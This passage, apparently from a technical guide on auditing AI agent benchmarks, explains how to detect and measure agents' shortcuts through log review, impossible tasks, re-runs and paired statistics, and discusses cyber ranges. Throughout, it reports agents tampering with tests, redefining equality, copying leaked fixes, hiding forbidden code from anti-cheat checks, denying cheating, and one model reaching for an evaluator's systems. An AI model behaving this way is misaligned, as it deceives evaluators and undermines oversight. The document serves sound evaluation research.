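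Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The share with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67.0% across benchmarks. Frontier Science had the highest rate, with 331 of 494, followed by AutoLab, with 24 of 36. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%. The researchers had preselected suspicious runs from five benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench), so the rates for those five don't describe ordinary runs.

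The Frontier Science figure covers only successful runs. The agents got credit through a shortcut in about a third of all 960 runs. Most of these shortcuts involved finding the source paper and copying its solution, which a scientist with an unsolved problem couldn't do. AutoLab's problems were more varied and included flaws in the grader, so its 66.7% includes more than infeasible actions.

### Rates among newer models

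Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 successful runs on five sets of tasks. One language model classified each run, and a second looked for evidence against that verdict. A confirmed violation required evidence of a specific exploit, of the agent's intention to use it, and of its relevance to the grade. These are the results for SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
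|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts if any successful attempt at it included a violation. Most of the fall in violations among the newest models came from fewer agents reading fixes in the commit history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour, because they didn't give every model the same access to that history or to the internet. The newest models may have had fewer shortcuts available.

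Fable 5's 73% probably overstates how much of its score depended on shortcuts. Fable 5.1 also passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had violations, and it had only 4 violations among all the tasks in its row. So at least 20 of the 36 appear to have been solvable without a confirmed violation, though by a newer model and perhaps under different conditions.

The quality of these verdicts is hard to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The language models matched them on all 31, but that comparison excludes the other eight, which people found hardest to classify.

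AISI counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in its tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its reviewer may miss cases. It also found that asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading the log. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

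In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers allowed unrestricted internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a majority of nine language-model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. In nearly all the violations, agents looked up the original source code.

### Tasks that no permitted action can pass

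An evaluator can detect shortcuts by setting a task that can't be passed without one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with coding tasks by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. Its "one-off" version changes one expected answer. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, the changed test might require it to reject 7. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so no straightforward program can pass both.

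The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed to leave them alone, prioritize the written specification, and stop if the two conflicted, so the correct score was zero. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers removed any altered test that passed with the original fix or with no change to the code, which left 349 tasks in each version.

On the one-off tasks, the cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Opus 4.1, 48% for Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. These models date from 2025, and the SWE-bench Pro results suggest that their successors may behave quite differently. A model's rate also varies between sets of tasks. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short programming puzzles.

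In its 2026 tests, AISI accidentally made a hacking exercise impossible by misconfiguring it. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a newer model can also go to great lengths when a task has no legitimate solution.

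ImpossibleBench mostly detects tampering and grader gaming, not infeasible actions. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it expected, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so every comparison returned true. A deployed coding agent could do all of these things to a company's own tests.

The same design could reveal infeasible actions, though. In the simulated phone company, an evaluator could have a customer ask for extra data on a suspended line that the agent has no authority to reactivate, and count the task as passed only if the sale goes through. No agent could pass in a correctly built simulation, so any pass would show that the agent had got around the rule, perhaps through the disabled check.

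An agent that often cheats on impossible tasks may cheat less often on tasks it can solve. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and call for a person on the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 also cheated far less with strict instructions (1% of the time) than with loose ones (92%).

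Impossible tasks are also useful for testing the reviewers that read logs, because any agent that passes one must have cheated. On the short programming puzzles, reviewers based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86 to 89% of the cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent was supposed to stop some database code from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent satisfied the test, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility". Newer reviewers are probably better, but an evaluator can check this with the same tasks before relying on them.

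### Evidence from each method

The table also includes executable contracts, the method that tests a tool against its own documentation.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Code and documentation | The benchmark has a known type of fault | New types of fault, and whether any agent used the fault |
| Executable contracts | Tools that the auditor can run, and their documentation | A tool breaks a documented rule | Undocumented rules, and faults that the test calls don't trigger |
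| Adversarial search | A benchmark that the auditor can run and attack | A route to undeserved credit exists | Routes the attacker doesn't find, and whether ordinary agents take them |
| Log review | Logs, submissions and scores | An agent used a shortcut and got credit, if the reviewer is right | Shortcuts the reviewer doesn't recognise, and the score without them |
| Impossible tasks | Tasks with no legitimate way to pass | This agent took some shortcut on this task | What the agent does on tasks it can solve |

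Audits that use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same benchmark without any of them being wrong. BenchJack broke SWE-bench Pro almost completely, which is a reason to repair the benchmark. But Luo and colleagues found no confirmed violations there by GPT-6 Astra, so there is also reason to keep Astra's score.

To measure how much a score depends on a shortcut, an evaluator still needs a second score obtained without the shortcut. HackDetect calculates the difference between the two scores only when someone has recorded the second.

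### Infeasible actions that look ordinary

All these audits compare a benchmark or an agent's behaviour with a written standard, such as a list of known faults, a tool's documentation or the intended solution. None of these standards describes the conditions in which a particular company will use the agent, so an auditor who doesn't know those conditions can read a complete log and see nothing wrong.

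In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, which a reviewer would normally treat as routine. But if the agent will work on a hospital's closed network, every success that needed a new package is in doubt. A trading agent's successes are also in doubt if its orders all fill at the closing price, even though its log contains only ordinary orders and confirmations.

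Audits can also flag legitimate strategies. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench forbade agents from looking up more details about a vulnerability online. CAISI later decided that agents should be allowed to download and inspect the target's source code, because human security researchers often do so. Its reviewers raised fewer false alarms when it clarified rules like this one.

HackDetect's verdict on the sorting network has the same difficulty, because HackDetect judges solutions against the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. If that ability is discovering new designs, copying the published network is a shortcut, but an engineer who just needs a good sorting network should copy it.

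A test for intention can miss infeasible actions as well. Luo and colleagues confirm a violation only if the agent knowingly chose the exploit or the act was deceptive by nature. This is sensible for judging an agent's conduct, but a robot that slides along a wall isn't deceiving anyone. (Their broader category of unearned passes doesn't require intention, though their reviewers would still need to know that real robots can't slide.)

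CAISI recommends that developers document which resources an agent should have during a test. It had to read other evaluators' published logs to learn that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access. A company can also list the tools, accounts, files and network addresses that its agent will have in deployment, then use a program to search the successful runs for anything that isn't on the list. The program can be quite simple. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes an example of a scanner that lists commands an agent tried but the test machine didn't have. The company's scanner would instead need to list commands that worked on the test machine but won't exist in deployment.

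Such a search would find the hospital agent's downloads, but not the sliding robot or the free trades, because "forward" and "buy" are on both lists. To find the last two, the evaluator needs measurements from the real setting, such as how far a robot moves after it touches a wall, or what price an order of that size gets.

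## Re-running the evaluation without the infeasible action

After an audit finds an infeasible action, the evaluator can remove it and run the agent again to measure how much the score depends on that action. This test, called an ablation, has five steps.

1. Name the action precisely enough for a program to block it. "Cheating" is too vague, but "reading commits made after the version under repair" will do.
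2. Remove the action if deployment lacks it, or charge its real cost if deployment has it at a price. The charge must apply during the run, as execution settings do in a trading simulator, so that the agent can respond to it.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the model, prompt, other tools, time limit, number of attempts and grader.
4. Run the agent again on the same tasks.
5. Compare the two results task by task, and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

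An agent may still use an action after being told not to, so a warning can't replace removing the action. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents data sets with planted shortcuts. In one, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up their values instead of predicting them. When the prompt warned against such shortcuts, the share of runs that exploited them fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose by 8.3 percentage points. A re-run that relied on the warning would have left most of the shortcuts' effect in the score.

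The third step is easy to get wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored higher with OpenAI's Codex program than with a plain terminal, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. If an evaluator closes a shortcut by moving the agent to a more restricted program, some of the drop in score may come from the change of program rather than the loss of the shortcut.

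### Why deleting the runs gives a different answer

It's cheaper to go through the old logs and delete every run that used the action. To see when this works, let u be the share of tasks that the agent passed with the shortcut, and p its pass rate on all the other tasks. Let q be the pass rate it would have had on the shortcut tasks without the shortcut. If the other tasks come out as before, then

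re-run score = (1 − u) × p + u × q.

Suppose the agent used the shortcut in a fraction u of runs, succeeded in a fraction p of the other runs, and would have succeeded in a fraction q of the shortcut runs if the shortcut had been unavailable. Deleting the shortcut runs gives a score of p, which is correct only if q = p, meaning the shortcut tasks are as easy for the agent as the rest. Counting them as failures gives (1 − u) × p, which is correct only if q = 0. The old logs contain u and p but not q.

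The coding-tool company Cursor has published results from before and after it restricted access to existing fixes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. gmagazine reports that the audit covered 731 runs, and that the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the commit history and restricted internet access. A score of 87.1% on 731 runs is about 637 passes, of which about 401 used a retrieved fix. Counting those 401 as failures would give a score of 32%, and excluding them would give 71%.

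Deletion came close to the real answer of 73.0% because q happened to be about 0.74, nearly the same as p. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up fixes. If it had looked up fixes mainly when it was stuck, q might have been 0.3. The re-run would then have given 49%, but deletion would still have given 71% because the logs would have looked the same.

The choice hardly matters when shortcuts are rare. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that improves its own software, removes one rewarded run from its Terminal-Bench score. On SWE-bench Pro, both of the systems it compares had accessed the official fixes, so it drops every task where either system did. This compares the systems on the same tasks, which is fairer than deleting each system's runs separately. But the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the dropped ones, so the result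 applies only to that subset.

A similar problem affects any rate calculated only from passed tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that when a model stops exploiting a task and fails it, the task drops out of the count. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, which had used an exploit on 12 of those 13.

### An image-navigation agent with and without wall sliding

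The result of a re-run can also depend on whether the evaluator lets the agent learn to do without the action. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) tested the same agent design in several ways. The agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to go to that place. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within one metre of the goal in at most 1,000 steps.

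Monaci and colleagues began their study because FGPrompt's reported success rate looked suspicious. This small network had learned only from navigation rewards, yet its 92% success rate was close to the 94% reported for DEBiT, a much larger network whose vision component had already been trained to work out the relative positions of two photographs. When they installed FGPrompt's code, they found that it left wall sliding on, the default in the Habitat simulator. Most comparable projects, including DEBiT, had it switched off.

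They then trained a small agent with FGPrompt's network, and a DEBiT agent, under both settings. These are the success rates in percent:

| Training | Test | Small agent | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| With sliding, then more training without | Without sliding | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| From scratch without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7 | 81.7 |

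For the small agent, the score dependence is therefore 29.0, 17.9 or 51.9 points.

The 29.0 points are what this trained agent loses if nobody changes it. Someone about to install it on a robot that stops at walls needs this figure. (The 54.6% isn't a forecast for the real robot, which will also have imperfect motors and a different camera.)

For a developer who has time to adapt the agent, the relevant figure is 17.9 points. The adaptation took 100 million training steps on top of the initial 500 million. No agent got the same extra training with sliding on, so some of the recovery could come from the extra training itself. That effect is probably small, since the researchers write that 500 million steps were enough for every agent to converge.

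The 51.9 points measure how much worse the training method does if the simulator never allows sliding. This matters to a researcher who is comparing methods or whose next agent will have to learn on real robots.

The last figure is, surprisingly, the largest. The agent trained for the realistic test scored 31.7%, while the agent trained for the unrealistic one scored 54.6%. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck during training and rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little practice at comparing its view with the photograph. To check this, they froze each agent's vision component and trained a small extra network to estimate the goal's relative position from its output. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the agent had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had not.

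So the infeasible action had helped the agent learn to see, and the agent could still use that ability without sliding. The 51.9 points include this lost learning, so they would greatly overstate how much of the existing agent's ability is not real.

For DEBiT, the three dependences are 31.0, 10.9 and 8.8 points, so training from scratch gives the smallest loss instead of the largest. Its vision component was already trained and stayed fixed, so it didn't need to reach many goals to learn how to compare images. An evaluator therefore can't infer the other two dependences from measuring one.

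The gap between the two agents changes even more. DEBiT leads by 6.9 points with sliding, by 4.9 when agents trained with sliding are tested without it, and by 50.0 when both are trained and tested without it. A laboratory that saw only the scores with sliding might reasonably choose the small network, since it needs less compute to run and scores nearly as well.

The tests used 994 episodes, which gives each rate a margin of error of about 3 points either way if the episodes are independent. The true margin is probably wider because the episodes share 14 buildings. Repeating the training could also change the results, and the tables give only one figure per setting. For DEBiT, it is reassuring that a version with a different memory design, trained from scratch, lost a similar amount (7.1 points instead of 8.8). These uncertainties are too small to explain a lead that grows from 7 points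 to 50.

### HackDetect's five score gaps

Shao and colleagues use the same subtraction in HackDetect:

score gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

The second score can come from a re-run or another defensible comparison. Shao and colleagues found five cases with such a score, two of them from *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of day-long tasks. All five are scored from 0 to 1.

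| Case | With shortcut | Without | Gap | Source of the second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, empty book summary | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | Scored the same submission again after checking that it was valid |
| EdgeBench, program synthesis | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 | Best observed submission that used the intended method |
| EdgeBench, fluid flow | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 | Best observed submission that used a physics model |
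| Causal discovery probe | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 | Data whose order did not reveal the answer |
| Frontier Science | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 | Runs that did not closely match the source paper |

The causal discovery case is the closest to an ablation, because the comparison removes the variable ordering that revealed the answer. In the WildClawBench case, the grader gave full marks to an agent that read a chapter and stopped without writing anything. Correcting the grader removes the whole score, but the agent had taken no infeasible action.

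In the fluid-flow task, the agent received the absolute error of each prediction after every submission. The errors from two different guesses are usually enough to work out a hidden number. For example, if a guess of 0 is off by 3 and a guess of 1 is off by 2, the answer is 3. After more than 400 submissions, the agent had a table of the hidden answers and a perfect score. An engineer predicting a new flow couldn't get these errors, because nobody would know the result yet. The comparison score of 0.165 comes from the best honest submission, so it doesn't show what this agent would have scored if it had spent those submissions on physics.

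The program-synthesis agent put a forbidden solution in a folder that the anti-cheating check skipped, and again the second score is the best honest one observed. Shao and colleagues describe the Frontier Science comparison as removing access to the answer, but the two averages seem to come from sorting existing runs by whether the agent found the paper. The agent may also have been less persistent in the runs where it didn't find the paper, which alone would lower those scores.

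The five gaps average 0.75, but Shao and colleagues rightly don't report an average. They could include only cases where someone had noticed a shortcut and also had a second score, and shortcuts with large effects are easier to notice. The cases also differ in kind, since one is a constructed probe, one is a single empty file, and one summarises many runs. Estimating the effect on a whole benchmark would also require knowing how often runs use the shortcut. If 5% of runs gain 0.8 from a shortcut, the benchmark's average rises by only 0.04.

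EdgeBench also describes a cleaner comparison that isn't among the five. An agent was training a simulated two-legged walker, and the judge always tested it on the same randomly generated course. The walker scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in a local test. The walker was the same in both tests, so nearly all its score depended on knowing the course in advance.

### How certain a paired difference is

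Suppose an agent passes 160 of 200 tasks. The evaluator removes the infeasible action and runs the agent again. The agent now fails 30 of the tasks it had passed and passes 4 that it had failed, so it passes 134 in total. Its pass rate drops by (30 − 4)/200, or 13 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual tasks. Let d be the old result minus the new one, so d is 1 for a lost pass, −1 for a gained pass and 0 otherwise. With n tasks, b lost passes and c gained ones,

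variance of d = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / (n − 1) = (34 − 3.38)/199 = 0.154

standard error = √(0.154/200) = 0.028.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the drop is 13 points with a margin of 5.4, or between 7.6 and 18.4. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 80% and 67% as scores on two unrelated sets of tasks, the margin would be 8.6 points. Pairing narrows the margin because a task's difficulty tends to be similar in both runs, so the random variation from which tasks are in the set partly cancels.

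Some of the 30 lost passes may not have depended on the shortcut, because the agent might have failed those tasks in any second run. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the original environment twice is a useful control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its method for finding changes in a model's behaviour. If the repeat run loses 10 passes and gains 10, perhaps 10 of the 30 losses would have happened with the shortcut still available. The best estimate of how much the score depends on the shortcut is still the net drop of 13 points, rather than the 15 points obtained by counting only the 30 lost passes.

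Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Miller calculates that, for a single score on tasks whose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. In a paired comparison, the variance from the choice of tasks is often smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where averaging cuts the paired standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

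All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. If 20 tasks come from one software project with the same leaked history, closing the leak may change the results on all of them together. To account for this, Miller adds up the differences within each project before calculating the standard error. On one reading test with many questions per passage, this kind of correction tripled the standard error of the score.

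A small, statistically insignificant drop doesn't prove that a shortcut is harmless. The evaluator should decide before the re-run how large a loss would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. If the agent loses 4 passes and gains 2 on 200 tasks, the drop is 1 percentage point, plus or minus 2.4. That excludes a loss of 5 points but not 3.

### When removal changes more than the action

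An evaluator can't use statistics to check whether they removed the right thing. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, agents had to describe the links and joints of an industrial robot arm from its 3D shape. Three models had each found a finished description online, in different places. Luo and colleagues blocked the external network and gave each model three new attempts. Only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed.

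Some of that drop may be unrelated to the published description. During its successful attempt, Fable 5 tried to install a standard library for 3D shapes, failed because there was no network, and wrote its own program to read the files. An engineer describing a new robot could probably install the library, even though they couldn't download the answer. An evaluator could separate the two effects by supplying ordinary software from a local copy and blocking the rest of the internet.

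Removing an infeasible action can add difficulty that also exists in deployment. A real robot can get stuck against a wall, so when a navigation agent loses points by getting stuck because it can't slide, those points should count as dependence on sliding. But the agents in Monaci and colleagues' study had no command to reverse. If the real robot can back away from a wall, the test without sliding is harder than deployment, and the drop in score overstates the dependence.

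Sometimes the evaluator's change doesn't remove the infeasible action. In a SWE-bench Pro task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the configuration file named the commit with the fix, but the software that ran the test never used that field. Deleting the field would have left the fix in the commit history, so the second score would have matched the first, and the evaluator might have concluded that the agent didn't need the shortcut. Replaying a recorded use of the shortcut can detect this problem, because the replay should fail if the shortcut is gone.

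Removing the action can also break the task, so Luo and colleagues also run the reference solution in the changed environment and check that it still passes. This shows that the grader accepts a correct answer, but not that an agent can find one. If no new attempt passes honestly, they treat the task as sealed but not yet ready for use.

Removing an action can also confuse the agent. If the prompt still mentions a tool that no longer exists, the agent may waste time trying to call it. The evaluator should update the instructions to match those in deployment, and can test for side effects with a sham change, which repeats the procedure without removing anything. For example, before deleting later commits from a project's history, the evaluator could rebuild the history with every commit included. If the agent's score drops after this rebuild, the drop must come from a side effect of the rebuild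 or from chance, since no commits are missing.

### Shortcuts that replace one another

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and needs the official fix for 20 of them. The fix is available both in the commit history and on the web.

| Commit history | Web | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 80 |
| Closed | Open | 80 |
| Open | Closed | 80 |
| Closed | Closed | 60 |

Closing only one source does not lower the score, because the agent uses the other. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would find no effect and miss the 20-point drop from closing both.

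Real agents do switch in this way. One did so when a repair to SWE-bench Pro left a second copy of the hidden test readable. Luo and colleagues report that in Cursor's audit, 57% of runs looked up the fix online and 9% searched the commit history. Blocking only the history would probably have changed the score little, partly because an agent that failed to find the fix there could search the web. Cursor blocked both, so the 14.1-point drop in score includes the effect of any such switching, but it can't be divided between the two sources.

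Testing removals one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If an agent needs both an administrator's password and an internet connection to install a forbidden program, removing either one eliminates every pass that relies on the program. If there are 20 such passes, the two separate drops add up to 40, but removing both eliminates only 20.

Testing every combination of k actions takes 2ᵏ sets of runs, which is 8 for three actions and 1,024 for ten. Removing all the suspected actions together and then restoring each one by itself takes only k + 2 sets, including the original. Removing them all shows how much the score depends on them jointly, and each restoration shows what one action can achieve alone. In the example with the fixes, restoring either source brings the score back from 60 to 80, so closing only one of them would not lower the score.

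The evaluator can remove only the actions already on its list of infeasible ones. A simulated shopkeeper that can no longer win discounts with invented quotes might start keeping goods it hasn't paid for. Its profit would hardly fall, so the invented quotes would seem to have contributed little to it. Luo and colleagues therefore audit the passes from the new runs by the same standard as the old ones. If the audit finds no infeasible actions, that result applies only to the agents and number of attempts they tested, and a more capable agent may still find an infeasible action that works.

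## When an unrealistic action may still be allowed

Every evaluation simplifies the real world, and many simplifications do no harm. For example, a simulated airline doesn't need aircraft to test an agent that only changes bookings. Whether a simplification undermines a score depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

Suppose a shop lets an agent retry each refund as often as it likes during testing, but the agent will get only one try with real customers. If the agent still fails 90 of 100 refunds, the shop can conclude that it isn't ready. If it passes 90, the shop learns much less, because some passes may have taken several tries. An unrealistic advantage makes high scores less trustworthy but not low ones, and an unrealistic handicap does the reverse. There are exceptions, such as the trading policy that earned more when trading became expensive. To support a claim that one agent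 is better than another, the simplification also has to affect both agents about equally, and wall sliding did not.

An action that would spoil a test can still be useful in training, as sliding was for the small navigation agent.

Some evaluators want the test to match deployment as closely as possible, while some accept any simplification that the developers disclose. Others deliberately give the agent extra means because they want to find out the most it could do.

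### The case for matching deployment

If a test matches deployment conditions, readers can treat its score as a forecast without correcting it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of hacking ability should include active defenders instead of only passive, vulnerable systems. Liu and colleagues want tests of tool-using agents to include timeouts, incomplete responses and hidden usage fees.

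Matching an evaluation closely to a deployment is expensive and ties the score to that deployment. It can also be dangerous, and in one case a less realistic test was the responsible choice. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after it tightened internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

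### What disclosure to the agent achieves

The disclosure rule comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, who treat a simplification as benign if and only if it is disclosed in text the agent can read, such as a tool's description, the prompt, or a message a tool returns.

A note that only programmers see doesn't excuse unrealistic behavior in a simulation. In τ²-bench's simulated airline, cancelled seats don't go back on sale. The audit lists this as a defect despite a note in the program's log, because the agent never sees the log. Another of the airline's tools skips an update to the flight database, which the audit accepts because the agent is never told that the update will happen.

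The rule makes an agent's behaviour easier to interpret. MedAgentBench confirms changes to a patient's record without making them. A careful agent that rereads the record will find the old value and may submit the change again, which looks like confusion in the log. If the prompt explained that the simulation doesn't save changes, a repeated request would more clearly be a mistake.

But a test can satisfy the rule and still produce a misleading score. The rule lets developers fix a defect by correcting either the code or the documentation. The developers of the simulated phone company could therefore restore the check that stops sales to suspended lines, or delete the sentence saying that a line must be active. If they deleted the sentence, the tool would match its description and pass the audit. The agent could still sell data to a suspended customer and get full marks for a sale that a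 real phone company's software would reject.

Bellibatlu and colleagues accept this limit and apply the rule only to whether a test measures the agent's behaviour fairly, not to what a reader infers from the name of a score. MedAgentBench's abstract reports an overall success rate of 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which combines looking up information with requesting changes. A hospital manager could easily take this to mean that the agent completed about 70% of the work. Telling the agent that the simulation doesn't save changes would not correct this misunderstanding.

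Disclosure can even make a test less realistic. An agent that knows its failures have no consequences has little reason to be careful, so its behaviour in the test becomes easier to explain but less predictive of how it would behave in deployment.

### Cyber ranges without defenders

An evaluator who gives the agent extra means on purpose is looking for an upper bound:

deployment score ≤ score with the extra means.

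This holds only if the extra means can't hurt the agent and every other condition is at least as favourable as in deployment. The second requirement is hard to meet, as tests of hacking ability show.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The range had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published later in 2026, notes that AISI's ranges still lacked all three.

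An alert on a well-defended network can lead someone to shut the intruder out, so conspicuous actions carry too little risk in the range. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The missing defenders make the range easier, but the results still aren't an upper bound on what the model can do. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of computation improves performance by about the same amount, with no observed plateau. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and a real attacker could easily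 spend more.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an unrelated fault.

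Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to incidents, as Zorz explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It also differed from a real attack in other ways, which don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team | Easier |
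| A configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended | Easier |
| One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons | Easier |
| The models' own safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public version |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human help | Harder than for an attacker who steers the model |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way |

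Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is compatible with the absence of defenders, because the success rate may be too high as a forecast for a company with a good security team and still understate what the models could do with a larger budget or a human partner. The score is informative as an upper bound only when it is low. If a model solves the range every time, the upper bound on its success rate in real attacks is 100%, which rules nothing out.

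In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on ranges without defenders, and 0 to 55% of the time on ranges with defending agents. The effect varied greatly between networks. On a simulated military network, a defender built on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a simulated company network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. These figures can't be used to scale down AISI's results, because the networks and attackers were different and the defenders were language models instead of human security teams.

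Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. A model can get better at attacking networks without getting much better at evasion, which a range with no defenders barely tests.

But real defenders also overlook things. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses, one weakness they found was a misconfiguration that took five chained steps to exploit and that routine review would probably have missed. A small company where nobody watches the network is in much the same position as the range, so leaving out defenders is fairly realistic for that company.

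The AISI results therefore support the claim that these models can break into a fairly secure network by themselves when nobody responds. They don't give a success rate against a monitored company, or show whether a model could stay hidden there. Anyone making a claim about misuse also has to specify the safeguards. The public gets closed models like GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, so a test without them shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so testing that kind of model without safeguards is realistic.

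### Tests that withhold ordinary tools

Evaluators who try to remove every unfair advantage can also remove tools that the deployed agent will have. Suppose a test blocks the whole web so that agents can't look up published answers to the test. A customer-service agent that would normally search the company's help pages has to guess the roaming fee for Norway, and fails. A saved copy of the help pages would let it search them without giving it access to the published test answers.

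Scripts and snapshots may also be allowed. An agent that has to correct 300 addresses would sensibly write a short script, and if the test requires it to click through every record, it may run out of steps. A coding agent can restore yesterday's files from a snapshot in real work, so a test that forbids this is harder than the actual job.

The harm from underestimating an agent depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A company that underrates an agent may buy a worse one or keep doing the work by hand. An underestimate is more serious in a test of whether a model is dangerous, because it makes the model look safer than it is. AISI's internet restrictions have this drawback, since real attackers can go online.

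A test that matched deployment at publication can also go out of date. Zorz quotes AISI's remark that a network like Zero Energy's, kept entirely on the company's own premises, "is unusual today". The model can change too. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the model launched with tighter safeguards. Anyone who calls a test realistic therefore needs to give a date and describe the deployment they mean.

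### A declaration for a customer-service agent

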